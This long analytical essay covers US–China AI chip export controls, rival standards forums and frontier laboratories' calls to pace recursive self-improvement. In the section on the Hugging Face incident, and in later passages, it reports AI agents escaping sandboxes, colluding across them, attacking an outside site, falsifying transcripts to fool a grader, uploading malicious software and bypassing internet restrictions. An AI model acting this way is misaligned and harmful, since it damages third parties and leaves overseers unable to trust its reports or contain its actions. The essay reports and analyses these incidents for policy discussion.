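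- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity that goes to American customers for use at home.
- Buyers must follow export-compliance and screening procedures.
- A third party in the United States must test the chips.
- Chips that pass through the United States on their way to China face a 25 percent tariff.

The licence thus uses the chokepoint in all three ways. The cap denies access above a set limit, the screening and testing provide information, and the tariff charges for access.

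Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned that month, said that shipments had stopped but gave no reason. By then Beijing had been restricting H200 imports for some time, and about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland.

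### The rule on rented compute

A new US rule restricting remote access to rented advanced AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual wording for an agency to use about its own regulation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the phrase as a sign that departments disagreed over whether to issue the rule at all.

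Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. TPP measures a chip's speed, weighted by the length of the numbers it works with:

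TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. A TPP of 12 million is therefore equivalent to roughly 760 chips, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA cites from TechCrunch.

A cluster of 760 H100s is small by frontier standards but large enough to train a competitive model. DeepSeek reported in late 2024 that the main training of its V3 model had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 with slower connections, which would take about five months on 760 chips. The threshold therefore exempts ordinary cloud customers and covers most attempts to train a competitive model. It would be hard to enforce using electricity bills, because 760 H100s draw only about half a megawatt, excluding cooling and other equipment.

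National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the rule counts capacity across linked data centres, so a landlord cannot evade it by spreading one job over several buildings. The rule also applies after chips are delivered. If a data centre in Dubai takes on a large Chinese tenant a year after buying its chips, it needs American permission then. Centres that already had such tenants must obtain a licence within 90 days. Suppliers have to ask who owns a data centre's customers, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is required when somebody else uses the chips to train models for Chinese companies.

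The rule has two apparent weaknesses. First, a Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected centres to run models it had trained elsewhere, because answering users' questions, unlike training a large model, does not require many closely connected chips. Second, BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its authority, and it had supported a bill in Congress to extend that authority. A data-centre operator that challenged the rule in court could cite the agency's own position as evidence that it lacked the power to issue the rule.

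BIS also now maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which *BIS Buys a New Toaster* treats as a surprise to much of the industry. This gives BIS leverage over any foreign company that wants a licence and has spent years renting chips to Chinese companies.

Nvidia may lose little revenue from the rule. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it could cut $44 billion to $62 billion from the company's data-centre revenue next year, but Kress told investors that unmet demand would make up the loss, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If she is right, the chips that data centres for Chinese tenants do not get will go to other customers, many of them American, and the gap in compute will widen as the Chinese tenants lose chips and American companies gain them.

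### Denying technology or making others depend on it

American policy seeks power from chips in two ways. One is to deny rivals the technology, and the other is to sell the whole American "stack" (chips, cloud services, models and applications) so widely that other countries come to depend on it. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order to pursue the second. It set up an American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies offer foreign governments complete packages and can get federal help with financing. The White House called for both strategies in its AI Action Plan that month, and the press release for the remote-access rule also includes a promise to promote "the global adoption of American technology".

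| | Deny | Export the stack |
|---|---|---|
| Where the power comes from | The rival has too little compute | Customers cannot easily leave |
| Main instruments | Export licences, remote-access rule, limits on tools | AI Exports Program, easier sales to partners |
| How it fails | Smuggling, rental, home-grown chips | Customers switch, or use the technology to overtake the seller |

The two strategies are compatible as long as the United States denies chips to China and sells them to everyone else. They conflict over sales to China, and the H200 was the main case. Huang argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the January licences by arguing that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Feith replies that chips sold to China help Chinese companies train better models and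 build cloud services for export, so a large market share in China could reduce the American share of other markets.

Much of this dispute is about what would happen without the sale. Suppose a batch of chips is worth 1 point to the United States in revenue and influence and 3 points to China. By the formula from the previous section, the United States should sell only if its rivalry coefficient ψ is below one third. But if Huawei would have supplied chips worth 2.5 points anyway, the sale gives China only 0.5 points more, so it makes sense at any ψ below 2. Huawei produces one or two percent as much as American companies, so the first calculation is closer to the truth for now, but it will become less accurate as Chinese factories improve.

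Smuggling weakens the effort to deny China chips but does not defeat it. The research group Epoch AI estimated that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025, according to Feith. The median estimate, about 660,000, would be a third of all China's compute. If a third of the Chinese laboratories' compute was also smuggled, perfect enforcement would have raised the American laboratories' advantage from 16 times to 24 times. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme involving shipments through Malaysia.

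Feith argues that denying China chips does not push it to make its own, since China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without any comparable American controls. These examples show that Beijing wanted self-reliance anyway, but not whether controls speed up that drive. They also show that China can dominate an industry given enough time, which is a problem for a strategy that depends on a lasting gap.

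The H200s in Hong Kong are better evidence. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so 600,000 of them provide almost as much compute as Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled through 2025. Chinese companies say publicly that they are short of chips, yet their government kept the H200s out. The obvious explanation is that Beijing would rather have less compute for a while than let its companies grow dependent on a supplier that Washington can cut off. If so, the strategy of making customers dependent on American chips has failed with China, the customer that mattered most, partly because the United States had used its control over the supply so openly.

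Feith suggests other explanations: Beijing was holding out for Blackwells, or its companies already had better chips through smuggling and rental. The new rule provides a rough test. If Beijing releases the H200s once rented compute becomes scarce, access to better chips probably mattered more than fear of dependence.

Washington has tried to make Chinese chips less attractive abroad. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), on the theory that the chips probably contain American technology or are made with machines that do. An Asian government that buys neither country's chips gets no data centre, so the warning is also an argument for buying American ones.

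### Pax Silica and the countries in between

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to bring the separate parts of the supply chain into one coalition. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine partners (Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates). In the text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories declare that "economic security is fundamental to national security" and commit to cooperate in enforcing their rules on sensitive technologies.

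The declaration does not name China. According to Tseng in The Epoch Times, it defines sensitive technologies as those that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Its immediate result is a plan for five working groups, on subjects from supply chains to the security of AI systems. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), by the Emirati state news agency WAM, says that participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months.

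Japan makes chip-making tools and South Korea makes memory, while the Gulf states have energy and money. But neither the Netherlands, home of ASML, nor Taiwan, home of TSMC, signed the declaration meant to protect the supply chain. They are its two hardest links to replace, and Washington still has to reach them through bilateral talks and its own export law.

Signing did not exempt Singapore from American export controls. The day after the signing, the Commerce Department published a rule that requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that the chips will be diverted to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they send BIS monthly reports on what they ship, how much and to whom. A Malaysian data-centre company must apply for a licence, while an American company operating in Malaysia only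 has to file reports. Renting from an American cloud company may soon be the easiest way for a Malaysian bank to get advanced compute. The rule helps the United States keep advanced chips from China while exporting its own technology stack, and Washington can use the monthly reports to track chips in the region.

The United States can also punish governments that tolerate evasion of its export controls. BIS may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a worse export-control status, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Malaysia's disclosure requirement looks like an attempt to avoid these penalties while keeping its data centres.

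Countries without a frontier laboratory want different things, but they all need compute that another government cannot take away at short notice. Some try to make themselves useful. India contributes engineers, critical-mineral refining capacity and infrastructure investment to Pax Silica, according to News India Times' *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (2026). Israel's AI chief, Erez Askal, speaks of "Collaborative Sovereignty", meaning technological independence through alliances, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. The phrase is close to a contradiction, because a country that gets all its chips through one ally has replaced dependence on outsiders in general with dependence on that ally.

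Others look to China, which has fewer chips to offer but gives its models away. Chinese open-source models had passed 10 billion downloads by July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one developer may account for thousands. Still, a model that a ministry has copied onto its own computers will keep working after a quarrel with Beijing, which is an advantage for a dependent country over an American cloud subscription. It also means China has less power to cut countries off than the American stack gives the United States.

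### Whose standard?

Chips are scarce, so a state gains power by withholding them, whereas a technical standard is valuable because everyone uses it. A standard can be a data format, a method of testing whether a model helps people make weapons, or a definition of what counts as an AI accident. A company that sells in two countries would rather pass one safety test than two, which gives governments a reason to agree on standards.

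Stephen Krasner explained why they do not in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), a study of how states divided up radio frequencies and regulated telecommunications. States often agreed that they needed common rules, and any of several sets of rules would have left them all better off than having none, but they fought over which to choose. The table applies his argument to AI with invented payoffs. The first number in each cell is the payoff for the United States and the second is the payoff for China.

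| | China uses the American standard | China uses the Chinese standard |
|---|---|---|
| **The US uses the American standard** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **The US uses the Chinese standard** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Both countries prefer either common standard to separate ones. Once they settle on the American standard, China would drop from 2 to 1 by leaving and the United States would drop from 4 to 0, so neither has a reason to cheat. The same holds for the Chinese standard. Such an agreement needs no inspectors, unlike an agreement to slow down, where each side might gain by secretly carrying on. But each side gains 2 points if the other gives way first, so each may hold out for years hoping the other will.

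The more rivalrous a government is, the more willing it is to put up with the drawbacks of two incompatible systems to deny the other side the larger share. With ψ measuring rivalry, accepting the American standard is worth 2 − 4ψ to China and separate standards are worth 1 − ψ, so China accepts only if ψ is below one third.

Krasner observed that powerful states decided who could take part, moved first, or changed the payoffs, rather than simply waiting for the other to yield. The American AI Exports Program changes the payoffs. Suppose that most other countries adopt the American stack, so that the United States would get 3 from keeping its own standard even if China refused to join. The United States would then have no reason to follow the Chinese standard, which would give it only 2. China could only choose between joining, for 2, and staying apart, for 1. The United States can thus win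 a contest with China over standards by getting countries such as Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates to adopt its stack, without negotiating with China.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests AI models, was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the department renamed it and expanded its duties. CAISI runs voluntary tests with American laboratories for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The department also told it to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies and to help secure American dominance of international AI standards.

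CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025 shows how these duties mix. It reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. That is useful to anyone considering DeepSeek, but the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also cited the report as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, while Chinese regulations require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Anyone designing a joint test would have to decide whether either of these counts as a safety matter.

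### Rival forums

What a standard says often depends on who takes part in writing it. Krasner found that developing countries with little radio equipment still won some concessions over frequencies, because the International Telecommunication Union gave each member one vote. China's proposals for AI would move decisions to bodies where the number of countries on each side matters. In July 2026 Xi announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi also called for the United Nations to play an important role and for countries to coordinate their governance rules and technical standards.

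The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, told the same conference that AI cannot be left to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a say in it. Poorer countries have good reasons to agree with him that are unrelated to China. Xi offered to help them build their own capacity. Jiji Press' *China Seeks to Expand Economic Influence through APEC Using AI* describes the offer as a way to draw emerging economies into China's economic bloc, though it can also be a way to help them.

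Trump answered on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. He told the other leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," and said he would not let anyone stifle super intelligence (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). In the same speech he called the technology "almost completely good" but said that its bad elements needed careful management. These positions are consistent. His government accepts some safety measures, such as testing by CAISI, the voluntary accord with American companies and talks with Beijing, as long as no international body can impose a rule on the United States, which has the most compute.

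Each side describes its own forum as open and the other's as a bloc. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said there should be no "exclusive groupings" in AI, Tseng reports. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO shortly before the APEC summit, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. China gave up nothing by making the offer, but accepting it would be a move toward the lower right of the table, because the United States would be joining an organisation that a rival founded in its own largest city.

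The signatories have not even agreed on what to call the subject. The declaration uses "super intelligence", but according to a footnote, some signatories call it artificial intelligence.

### How a rival reads a safety rule

China's government treats the remote-access rule purely as an act of power. The foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports.

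On 24 November China instead extended the suspension of its export controls on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, had argued that Beijing needed to stop the spiral of new American controls, and that bringing back its own controls on rare earths would wreck the trade truce (quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). But the extension lasts only two months, after a suspension of a year, so China could soon bring the controls back.

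Much of what the rule requires would be useful for safety. It makes suppliers ask who their large customers are, how much compute each one uses and who ultimately owns them, and the answers would help show whether a reckless company was training a dangerous model. But the rule applies according to the customer's nationality, not what the customer does with the chips. A Chinese laboratory needs an American licence to go above 12 million TPP and an American one does not, however careful either is.

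A rival can roughly judge a rule's purpose by checking whether it also binds the country that wrote it. The remote-access rule fails this check, and CAISI's tests partly pass it, since they cover American models too. Chinese proposals deserve the same scrutiny. When Xi called for secure and controllable AI in July, he also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", which in practice means American export controls. A global agreement on those terms would give China access to chips as well as making AI safer.

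A government can also use its power over chips against its own country's companies, as American laboratories learned in June when the White House used export law against two of Anthropic's models. Because the order targeted an American company, Beijing could hardly take it as an attempt to hold China back, but it showed how much one president could do with a law that Congress had written for foreign trade.

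A rule that applies to every country can still favour one of them. Suppose the American and Chinese governments agreed to ban training runs above a certain amount of compute. If they set the limit above what Chinese laboratories can reach, only American laboratories would have to slow down, and the gap would close. If they set it below what Chinese laboratories already use, both countries would have to stop their largest runs, but the United States would still have more chips for running existing models. The negotiators would therefore disagree about where to set the limit, even though safety researchers might accept either one.

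## Why laboratories fear uncontrolled growth and ask for coordination

Safety researchers may not mind where a limit on training runs falls, because they care less about who is ahead than about how fast everyone is moving. They are alarmed mainly because AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building new ones.

### The feedback loop

*RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. Laboratories today worry about a loop that begins when a company gives its newest model part of the research, such as writing code and running experiments. The researchers get more done, so the next model is ready sooner. That model can take over more of the work, so its successor arrives sooner too. People have less and less time to study each model before it helps build the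 next.

Defects could build up along the way. Anthropic warns that rare cases of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, "could compound as the models build their successors". The quotation appears in a legal analysis by Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

How fast the loop turns depends on how much each model helps and how much harder each step is than the last. If every new model makes research s times as fast, but its successor takes d times as much work, then

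next building time = last building time × d / s

Suppose the first model takes six months to build and s is 1.5.

| Months to build | Each step equally hard (d = 1) | Somewhat harder (d = 1.25) | Much harder (d = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Third | 2.7 | 4.2 | 6 |
| Fourth | 1.8 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Fifth | 1.2 | 2.9 | 6 |

If safety researchers need three months to study a model, they fall behind at the third model in the first column, at the fifth in the second, and never in the last. The pattern in the first column cannot continue forever, because it would fit an unlimited number of models into 18 months. Eventually something AI cannot speed up, such as the supply of chips, would limit the pace. But the laboratories' fear does not depend on the loop continuing forever, because a few rounds could be enough to leave safety research behind.

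### What the laboratories have measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, has the fullest set of figures. Anthropic said it had not reached full recursive self-improvement by then.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by Claude, its model | Over 80% in May 2026, low single digits before February 2025 | Writing code is only part of research |
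| Code added per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | Counts lines, not their value |
| Staff members' estimates of their own output | 4 times as much with AI (median of 130 people) | Anthropic itself expects that the true figure was lower |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | Another copy of Claude judged success |
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | 3 times in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 | People fixed the goal and the score in advance |
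| Choosing the next step in a research session | Beat the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the human had taken a detour |

In its most ambitious test, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The test measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The experiment is mildly good news for control because it suggests that models can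 speed up safety research too, in which case S in the earlier example would rise along with A.

An eightfold increase in code speeds up the whole laboratory by less than eight times, because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose it takes 40 of the 100 days needed to build a model. If that part goes eight times as fast and the rest does not change, the total falls to 65 days, so the laboratory works about 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic expects human review to become the next bottleneck. A company in a hurry could remove that bottleneck by letting models check one another's work. Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed change, but estimates that this would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service.

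METR doubts that staff surveys can show how much AI speeds up research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, cites METR's own work on how badly people judge such effects. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster when they had actually become 19 percent slower. But the review also faults Anthropic's report for overlooking that AI could accelerate research substantially before it automates all of it.

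METR's later estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled in a year is the best outside evidence for the loop. But it applies to well-specified tasks and compares only two periods, so it does not show a lasting doubling of overall progress. Anthropic's own figures do not show one either. The length of task that models can complete now doubles every four months instead of every seven, which is 1.75 times as fast. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, but the figures in the June essay end in May and do not cover that period. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, found "some marketing" in that essay along with sincere belief. The evidence supports a real acceleration, but does not yet show that the acceleration is self-reinforcing.

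### The Hugging Face incident

Amodei gives the July attack on Hugging Face as his other reason for wanting to slow down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that OpenAI was running an unreleased model on ExploitGym, an internal test of how well AI can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in separate sandboxes, or sealed-off computing environments, but they communicated through a software repository that the sandboxes shared. Together they broke into Hugging Face to look for some of the answers, then altered their transcripts to mislead the automated grader.

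METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

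The agents had been told to hack, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a model would do on an ordinary task such as writing a letter. Better isolation might also have prevented the attack. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, considers it irrelevant whether such incidents come from uncontrollable technology or negligence. The cause does affect the remedy, because a company can fix a poorly isolated sandbox without slowing its research. But nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, cooperate across sandboxes or deceive the grader, and a better sandbox would not remove those tendencies.

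Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast assumes that capabilities keep growing while alignment stays as poor as it was in July, and no measurement supports the time frame. According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), he also says that milder incidents have occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic, whose Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library of Python software.

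### Why a worried laboratory does not simply stop

Anthropic argues that stopping alone would change which company is in front without making the industry more careful. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. Suppose Anthropic believes that things have an 80 percent chance of going well if it stays in the race, 60 percent if it leaves, and 90 percent if everyone slows down together. It should then want everyone to slow down, but keep going if the others refuse, which is roughly its public position.

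This reasoning is weak because every company can use it. Felstead notes that each laboratory may think itself more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should continue, but they cannot all be right. He recalls that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a letter asking all laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused, since none could be sure that the others would.

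A binding agreement could solve that problem, but it might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn a deal to limit output without considering its justification. A joint pause is, in form, a deal among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

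Felstead uses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. Under the scheme, outsiders or the companies test models for dangerous capabilities, and when one model fails, every company pauses work on similar ones. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. A formal pact among the companies is the riskiest, because the features that would make it work, such as firm commitments, notification, checks and penalties, are also the evidence a prosecutor would need.

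Courts might not accept safety as a defence under antitrust law. A professional association of engineers once banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the US Supreme Court rejected the argument. Even a company that expected to win could face years of litigation and the risk of damages of three times the harm. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the prospect of antitrust scrutiny may also deter companies from milder cooperation, such as joint safety tests and information sharing. The cleanest solution would be a law that orders every frontier developer to stop at defined thresholds, because obeying it would not count as a conspiracy.

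### What the laboratories ask for

The requests grew during 2026. In June Amodei wanted mandatory tests for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's essay on self-improvement that month went further. Scientific American quotes its call for "the option to slow or temporarily pause", to which Anthropic attached the condition that other leading developers verifiably do the same. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) describes the essay as a call for an industrywide pause, a stronger request than the quoted wording.

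"Pacing the Frontier" is also the title of a letter by laboratory staff, which Amodei's September essay links to. Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen in order. Companies would let evaluators work among their employees, much as government supervisors do at some banks. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where antitrust law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

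He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He argues that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could now greatly reduce the risk.

On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for American legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises them:

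- Companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
- Companies admit embedded evaluators.
- A company waits, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before it uses a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.
- Companies meet mandatory safety thresholds before they advance further.

The waiting period is meant to slow the feedback loop. If every model needs its predecessor's help, a wait of 60 to 90 days limits the loop to four to six cycles a year. The wait would start to matter around the third or fourth model in the first column of the earlier table, when building times fall below three months. But it would not limit how much capability each cycle adds. It would also leave people two or three months to find out whether a model is safe to use as a researcher, and nobody has shown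 that this is enough.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a shorter text. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, they proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Companies would relax the limits as their confidence in safety methods grew, and would have to prove at each capability threshold that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They wanted common standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind.

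Any such threshold needs a unit, and OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives every correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Better models score lower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as letting a model reason step by step before it answers. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore let a company keep making its models more capable by other means. OpenAI's published data also come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

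| | Asked of companies | Asked of the US government | Asked of several governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Slow down or pause if others verifiably do | Require tests of dangerous models | Nothing specific, though the pause would have to cover several countries |
| Amodei, September | Admit embedded evaluators; agree on limits | Make evaluators compulsory; permit coordination | Democracies coordinate with one another, then with authoritarian states |
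| Amodei, November | Adopt the measures before a law requires them | Pass a law based on the five principles; tighten export controls | Coordination between the United States and China on safety |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Prove safeguards at each threshold; share standards | Nothing | Nothing |

The plan in the last row is the weakest because it gives nobody the power to enforce it. A company could announce that its safeguards were adequate and carry on.

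### What they have held back so far

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, by six weeks, from November to January. The company says that no incident prompted the delay. Gangwar reports that it also introduced a 14-day wait before a new model may help improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait about four to six times as long. The six-week delay is also much shorter than the extra year or two that he says could greatly reduce the risk.

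Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay sets Anthropic back. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, suggests that the company may have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. A third, Jacob Young, replies that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. That is plausible, but it relies on employees to check the pause, which is meant to be the evaluators' job.

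OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it says put it at a serious competitive disadvantage. Unlike Anthropic, it was reacting to incidents. During training, an agent had bypassed internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's agents had also entered government websites without authorisation. Webtekno reports that it was unclear whether the pause was still in force by the time of the Altman–Brockman text.

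Both companies have given evaluators access, though on narrower terms than they promised. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a blog post by thezvi, gives some of the terms. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These investigations are serious but time-limited, whereas Altman had pledged continuing access similar to an employee's.

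Other companies are less willing to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that an industrywide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Meta's delay shows that a company can hold a model back without an agreement, but not that its competitors will do the same. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not stop the feedback loop, because companies could still use the withheld models to help build the next ones.

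### Sincere fear or self-interest?

Some conservative publications support David Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture. The American Conservative argues that Amodei's plan would create a cartel, since only rich and established companies could afford to comply. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the plan to a drug company designing an approval process too expensive for generic drugmakers. Both worry about the effect on open-source models, which compete with the paid products of Anthropic and OpenAI. The American Conservative also alleges that some evaluators are too close to Anthropic. It cites a $1 billion contract with the consulting firm Accenture, and funding for METR from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

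The argument about costs is weak for rules that apply only to frontier models. Scott Alexander estimates that the tests required by existing state laws cost at most a thousandth of what it takes to train a next-generation model, so a startup that can pay for the training could afford the tests too. The argument about open-source models is stronger, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already copied. A government that takes this seriously may have to block such models before release, which would protect the companies that sell access to closed ones.

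Pacing also favours whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market. Karpf agrees that competition for profit is dangerous, but concludes that the industry should not police itself. Amodei agrees at least in part. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

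Some readers took the September essay as advertising ahead of the share sale. That explanation fits the November essay less well, because Anthropic had gone public by then and a delayed product would not obviously appeal to shareholders. Money can also push a company to hurry. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $50 billion at the end of September and then stayed roughly flat for two months, leaving it about 20 percent below the company's goal, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. Brockman told staff that revenue would be the company's most important business metric. A long pause would be hard to reconcile with the revenue goal, although a short one might free chips for paying customers.

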